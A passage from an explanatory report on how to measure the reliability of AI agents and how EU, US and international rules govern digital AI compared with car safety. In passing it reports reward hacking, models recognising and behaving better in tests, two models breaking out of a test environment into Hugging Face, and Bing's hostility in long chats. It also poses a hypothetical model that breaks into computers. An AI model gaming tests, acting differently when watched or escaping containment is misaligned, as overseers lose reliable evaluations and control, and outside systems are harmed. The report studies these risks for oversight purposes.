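The tests have to be independent, though. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and had a language model rephrase each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 100, and the limit would be close to 3 per cent. Developers often use a second model to detect harmful acts, and if it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

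### A hundred steps in a row

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long task. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps.

```
100 steps at 99.9% each:    0.999^100  ≈ 90%
1,000 steps at 99.9% each:  0.999^1000 ≈ 37%
100 steps at 99% each:      0.99^100   ≈ 37%
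```

But agents can often recover from errors. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 10,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Recovery doesn't help when the agent can't see the error, as with the wrong Maria Garcia, or can't reverse it, as with a payment.

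Errors aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures. But a company that knows which kinds of request its agent always gets wrong can send those requests to staff.

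Steps may also become less reliable as a session goes on. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after long conversations had led it to become hostile or profess love for users. A test of only short conversations would probably have missed this behavior.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks difficult enough to take a professional two hours. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes much faster.

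In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

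This is extraordinary progress, but a company wouldn't let an agent that fails half the time edit its customer records. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. For GPT-5, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR (2026) has published the formula that connects the two:

```
Chance of success on a task of length t:  1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
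Horizon at success rate p:                h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
```

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. The last column below assumes the same β for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 27-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
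| 80% | 25 minutes | about 5 hours |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The bottom row is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Its curve also fits short tasks badly, since models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial. As an experiment, METR changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 per cent horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. A model's headline figure can therefore fall even when the model becomes more reliable on easy tasks.

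The exact horizons are uncertain in other ways too. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model may have seen those tasks in training, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks simply have a large effect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the horizons are good evidence of rapid improvement, but a regulator couldn't use them as a failure rate.

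### Does the progress carry over to real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answers, whereas real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A manager could learn very little about the agents' reliability at any one kind of task from an average across all of them.

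In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete in real work. He calculates that at 80 per cent success, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios are very rough, because the estimates were converted from scores on a different index and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratios were five times too high, a company that relied on the benchmark would badly overestimate its agent.

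Two smaller tests of the newest models support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks required judgement and were far harder than correcting an address, so the results don't mean that the database agent would do badly.

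### Asking the same thing five times

Suppose an airline's AI agent approves a refund three times out of five when customers make the same request under the same policy. Its average success rate wouldn't show that customers in identical situations get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four properties separately from accuracy. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time, and robustness is whether it still works when wording or data formats change or tools fail. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, depends on how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

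Researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were. They scored the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs.

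| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

By design, an agent that always fails gets the highest score, because a company can plan around a task that its agent never completes.

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but rewording a request affected them more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a problem.

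The newest models in the study broke the rules much less often than older ones, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On the general tasks, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. This matters for any company that wants its agent to hand difficult cases to staff. If the agent reports 70 per cent confidence on every request, and 70 per cent of its answers are correct, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone decide which requests to check.

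The safety results need the most caution. In the airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A model with no violations in all 26 tasks could still break the rules on about 11 per cent of similar tasks if the five runs of each task add little new evidence. A second model judged the results and may have made mistakes. The safety score also multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, so serious violations in 1 per cent of tasks get the same score as minor ones in 4 per cent, although most companies would worry far more about the serious ones.

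### What software makes easier

Besides the low cost of tests, developers of digital AI have other advantages over carmakers. An agent's logs can contain every request, tool call and result, so investigators don't need to reconstruct what it did. Before installing a new version, the database company can also test it by replaying last month's requests on a copy of its database.

If the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording won't contain the customer's answer. The company then needs a simulated customer, who may be more patient than a real one. A replay also may not reproduce a failure. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness where they could, but differences in rounding and server load can still change what a model does.

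A developer can also send a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose the service with 10 million daily tasks gives 1 per cent of them to the new version. If the old version commits a harmful act in one task out of 10,000 and the new one is twice as bad, the developer would see about 20 harmful acts a day instead of the expected 10, and could withdraw the new version within a day or two. If the old rate is one in a million, the developer would expect only one harmful act every ten days and would need about three months to detect a doubling reliably, by which time it might have released another version.

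### When the test isn't the job

Crash rates are measured on the roads where the cars carry passengers, but most reliability figures for AI come from tests. If the tests contain too many easy requests, the failure rate will look too low. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, or an agent may look up the answers online. METR keeps most of its tasks private to keep them out of training data. It also has people review suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes the test without doing the work.

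More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it was being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 clean tests would then be informative, and the service with 10 million daily tasks could commit up to 15,000 harmful acts a day. In practice, nobody can make this correction because the percentage is unknown. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Replaying real requests should make tests harder to recognise, but a copied database may still contain clues.

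Updates are a problem here, as they are for cars. Waymo knows when it changes its software, but a company that rents a model may not know when the supplier changes it. The company could ask for a fixed version and run the same 1,000 requests every night to check for changes. This test would probably detect a change that affects more than 0.3 per cent of such requests, but not one that affects one in 100,000.

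Even an accurate failure rate is hard to judge without a human rate to compare it with. Police records show how often people crash, but few companies know how often their staff edit the wrong record. METR mentions research that puts human error on trivial tasks at between one in 200 and one in 100. At that rate, people doing 10 million trivial tasks a day would make 50,000 to 100,000 errors. Most would be harmless, so they aren't comparable with 3,000 harmful acts, but perfection is probably the wrong benchmark. The database company could set a fairer benchmark by checking a random sample of edits its staff made before it started using the agent.

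### Incidents without a denominator

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They rely heavily on news reports, so they probably miss failures that don't make the news, such as an agent sending a parcel to the wrong address. The descriptions can also be out of date, as with the Replit entry.

Crash reports on automated cars are much more complete than AI incident databases, because the law requires them. The crash reports don't include mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. No AI incident database records how much the systems are used. If the number of chatbot incidents doubled in a year while the number of conversations tripled, the incident rate would have fallen by a third, but the database would show only the doubling.

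Incident databases are still useful for finding hazards. For example, an engineer looking for ways an agent might damage a database could learn from the Replit incident. Researchers could also compare the kinds of incidents that different systems cause, as Jang did with crashes, although journalists' choices about what to report would distort the comparison. To calculate rates, researchers would need AI developers to publish the number of tasks or conversations by type. Developers could count these far more easily than carmakers can count miles driven in the rain.

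Many harms would still be missing, because the victims may never connect them to an AI system. A customer whose letters stop arriving might blame the post office. The database company can look for such cases by having staff check a random sample of the agent's finished requests against what the customers asked for. If they checked 3,000 in a month and found no wrong edits, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. With 600,000 requests a month, there could still be up to 600 wrong edits.

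## Which standards and laws already govern digital AI, and how do they compare?

The database company could check 3,000 of its agent's finished requests every month, but no AI law requires it to. European Union law focuses on sensitive uses of AI and on the most capable models. California and New York each have a law for developers of the most capable models, and the international standards are voluntary. An ordinary office agent mostly falls outside all of these laws and standards.

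### Four levels of risk

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*.

| Risk | Examples | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; apps that "undress" people in photos | None, because the use is illegal |
| High | Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores borrowers | Risk management, documentation and an assessment before sale |
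| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters; probably the database agent | Almost none |

Before a high-risk system is sold, its provider, usually the company that develops it, has to show that the system meets the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a CV sorter carries out this assessment itself. Only some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside check, must be assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. A carmaker, by contrast, needs an authority's approval before it can sell a car in the EU. An outside check might be especially useful for a CV sorter, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether it misread their CV.

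National authorities enforce most of these rules. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, and 7 per cent for a banned use.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on sale before the duties take effect can stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This exemption is reasonable for a machine that doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but it gives software companies a reason to classify every update as minor.

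### The standards are late

The EU postponed these duties partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, originally had until April 2025 to deliver them, and the deadline was then extended to August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

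EN 18286, on quality management, was the first harmonised standard to be cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider can use EN 18286 to show that it is well organised, but not that its CV sorter is accurate. Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is planned for publication in January 2027.

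To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have decided that an AI standard can skip the final vote if the earlier consultation has a positive result, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments are then held for the next version, so a mistake that a reviewer finds may still appear in the published standard. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary.

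### Duties on the models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever people use them for. Every provider must give certain documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on its model. This partly helps the database company, which can't inspect or retrain the model it rents. If the provider doesn't supply the documentation, a company that builds its own agent can complain through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

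Developers of the most capable models have further duties because their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as from biological weapons made with a model's help or from loss of human control. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

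A voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. Signatories write a company-wide safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This resembles the safety management system that UN rules require of a robotaxi company.

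Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta hasn't (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signing doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

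An early incident showed why the office needs information. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result.

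Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### International standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, assigns responsibilities and audits itself. It can also pay an outside certifier, who normally audits it every year and renews the certificate every three years. The only penalty for failing to meet the standard is losing the certificate.

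ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's procedures and doesn't require its products to meet any level of safety. The standard shares its structure with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A long-standing criticism of ISO 9001 is that a company could get a certificate for making unsafe products, as long as it made them all the same way.

ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, also tries to connect AI with functional safety. It divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to Class I. Class II doesn't fully meet those standards, but extra measures can make up for the gaps. For Class III, no known measures are enough. TR 5469 also separates uses by how directly the AI affects safety, so a learned detector that triggers a robot's emergency stop needs more scrutiny than AI that helped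 an engineer design the stop button.

A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would add requirements. Both documents concern the safety functions of machines, so they would matter to a chatbot's developer only if someone connected the chatbot to a machine.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and say how they assessed each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can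 seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes a chatbot that recommends a fatal drug dose to one person. Loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported.

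New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but lawmakers dropped the ban when they brought the text closer to California's.

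The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly over concerns about AI, so a bill that removed state protections without replacing them would probably face stronger opposition.

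### The rules side by side

The first table compares what each set of rules requires before release. TR 5469 isn't included because it has no requirements.

| Rules | What they regulate | Level of safety | Evidence | Independent assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A driving system and its maker | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a careful, competent driver | Safety case, tests, management audit | By an authority, before approval |
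| ISO 13482 | A personal care robot | Acceptable risk from each hazard | Tests, measurements, design checks | Optional |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | A system with a sensitive use | Remaining risk judged acceptable | Risk management, tests, documentation | Only for some biometrics and products |
| AI Act: systemic-risk models | A model | Under the Code, the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Model tests, safety framework, model report | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
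| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | None for the product | Policies, records, internal audits | Optional |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A developer | None beyond the developer's own framework | Published framework and model reports | None required |

The second table covers what happens after release.

| Rules | Incident reports | Power to remove the product | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Promptly for critical events; data every year | The authority can withdraw its approval | The authority checks how the company manages changes |
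| ISO 13482 | None | None, though product safety laws may provide it | Left to the maker |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Within 15 days, or sooner for the worst incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | New assessment after a substantial change |
| AI Act: systemic-risk models | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Commission can "request" withdrawal | The developer updates its model report |
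| ISO/IEC 42001 | A plan for telling users | None | The organisation's own procedure |
| SB 53 and RAISE | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | None | New report after a substantial change |

The rules for digital AI come closest to those for cars on incident reporting, but are much weaker on independent assessment. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the fact that the most demanding duties on models rest on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check. None of these rules sets a benchmark for models comparable to the careful driver for cars. Setting one would be hard for a model with thousands of uses, but without it, an authority can't easily show that a model is too dangerous to stay on sale.

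### Can anyone order a model withdrawn?

Suppose a developer keeps selling access to its newest model despite knowing that the model sometimes breaks into other companies' computers. California and New York could fine the developer for failing to publish or report what the law requires, but neither state's law lets officials take the model off the market. To do that, officials would have to persuade a court to act under some other law.

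The EU can do more. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But Article 93 gives the Commission no way to remove the model directly. If the developer had a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. If the model brought in €10 billion a year, that would be about three weeks of its sales.

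The AI Office has a stronger power over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built by the same company or group as their underlying model. Regulation 2026/1744 gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority over most of these systems, including the power to withdraw or recall a system after finding that it broke the rules or endangered people. National authorities have similar powers over most other systems. The European Commission's *Article 83* also allows them to withdraw a high-risk system for paperwork errors that the provider doesn't correct in time.

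The EU can order a developer's chatbot off the market but can only request the withdrawal of the model behind it. Hundreds of other companies' products may be running on the same model, and several national authorities might have to deal with those separately. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高.

Abruptly withdrawing the model could also do harm, since every agent that relied on it would stop at once. Restricting the model would often be a better first step, much as California barred Waymo from freeways without banning it from city streets. For the model that breaks into computers, the Commission could ask the developer to block its internet access and leave the rest of the service running.

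### What developers' own frameworks leave out

SB 53 and the Code both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo led by researchers at Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established risk standards. These include ISO 31000 for general risk management and ISO 14971 for medical devices.

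The frameworks are more concrete than the general risk standards. They list specific dangers and set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Some also cover the reporting of serious incidents and testing by outsiders, which the general standards rarely do.

But the frameworks often don't define risk, justify their thresholds, or connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a serious omission because capability is only one part of risk. If two models are equally good at hacking, one that a hundred million anonymous people can use is more dangerous than one restricted to 50 vetted security companies, but a framework based only on hacking scores would treat them the same.

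Ziosi and colleagues also found that most frameworks are vague about whether the people responsible for risk will have enough staff and money. They recommend that developers justify their thresholds, decide in advance which results would stop a release, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Most of these practices are already familiar in car engineering.

The established standards also have problems. They are often abstract and weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches. This seems right, though a developer could adopt all the vocabulary and still choose a threshold that allows its next release.

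### A software standard comes back to cars

The Dutch proposal of October 2026 would regulate how carmakers manage their AI, without special tests for it. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal draws on ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't specific to vehicles, and on the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The AI management system would also cover monitoring on the road, and would be in addition to the management systems that UN rules already require for safety, cybersecurity and software updates.

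An audit of a management system could miss a problem like Waymo's school bus failure, which followed a software update. The auditor would have asked whether Waymo had a procedure for repeating old tests after an update, and the procedure might have seemed adequate even if its tests left out the situation that caused the failure. Authorities could also require each release to pass a fixed set of simulated situations, including stopped school buses, while keeping most of the flexibility the Dutch want.

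Household robots will also soon face requirements based on those for digital AI. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the European Commission to add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and to apply them by August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, robot makers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

### Do process rules make products safer?

The history of American car safety only partly supports the case for process rules in AI. Supporters of such rules argue that vehicle safety matured through disciplined engineering and compulsory reporting, and that AI can follow the same path. In 1966, when Congress passed the law behind the federal car standards, about 5.5 people died per 100 million miles driven, five times the rate in 2013. Better roads, seat belts and campaigns against drink-driving contributed to the fall. The federal standards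 set measurable requirements for cars, and recalls dealt with many of the remaining defects, but regulators didn't certify carmakers' management procedures. The American record is therefore better evidence for crash data, product tests and recalls than for management certificates.

One danger of safety standards is that companies may comply only on paper. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while the certifier TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system. The company knew in advance when the auditors were coming and hid the silicone before they arrived. By the time French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. Christoph worries that the AI Act could similarly produce documents that satisfy the law but contain no useful safety information.

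Auditors can reduce this danger by testing the product as well as reading the procedures. For the database agent, they could arrive unannounced and choose their own sample of finished requests to check. A company would find it much harder to prepare for that than for an interview about its training plan.

Critics also object that companies help write the standards they will have to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Some company involvement is unavoidable, because companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. It would matter less if outsiders could see who had asked for which changes. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European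 Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Another fear is that standards will freeze the technology. The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At the current rate METR reports, the length of software task that AI can complete would double about 13 times in four years. A standard that prescribed a particular test could be useless by the time it was published. Process rules stay useful longer because they don't depend on how a model works, but that also makes them easier to satisfy on paper.

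Compliance costs fall most heavily on small developers, since a company of ten people may have to write many of the same documents as one of ten thousand. Regulation 2026/1744 allows all small and medium-sized companies to use a simpler form of quality management, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with large revenues. Although size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, it is a poor guide to the harm the company can do, because a small company's CV sorter can wrongly reject as many applicants as a large one's.
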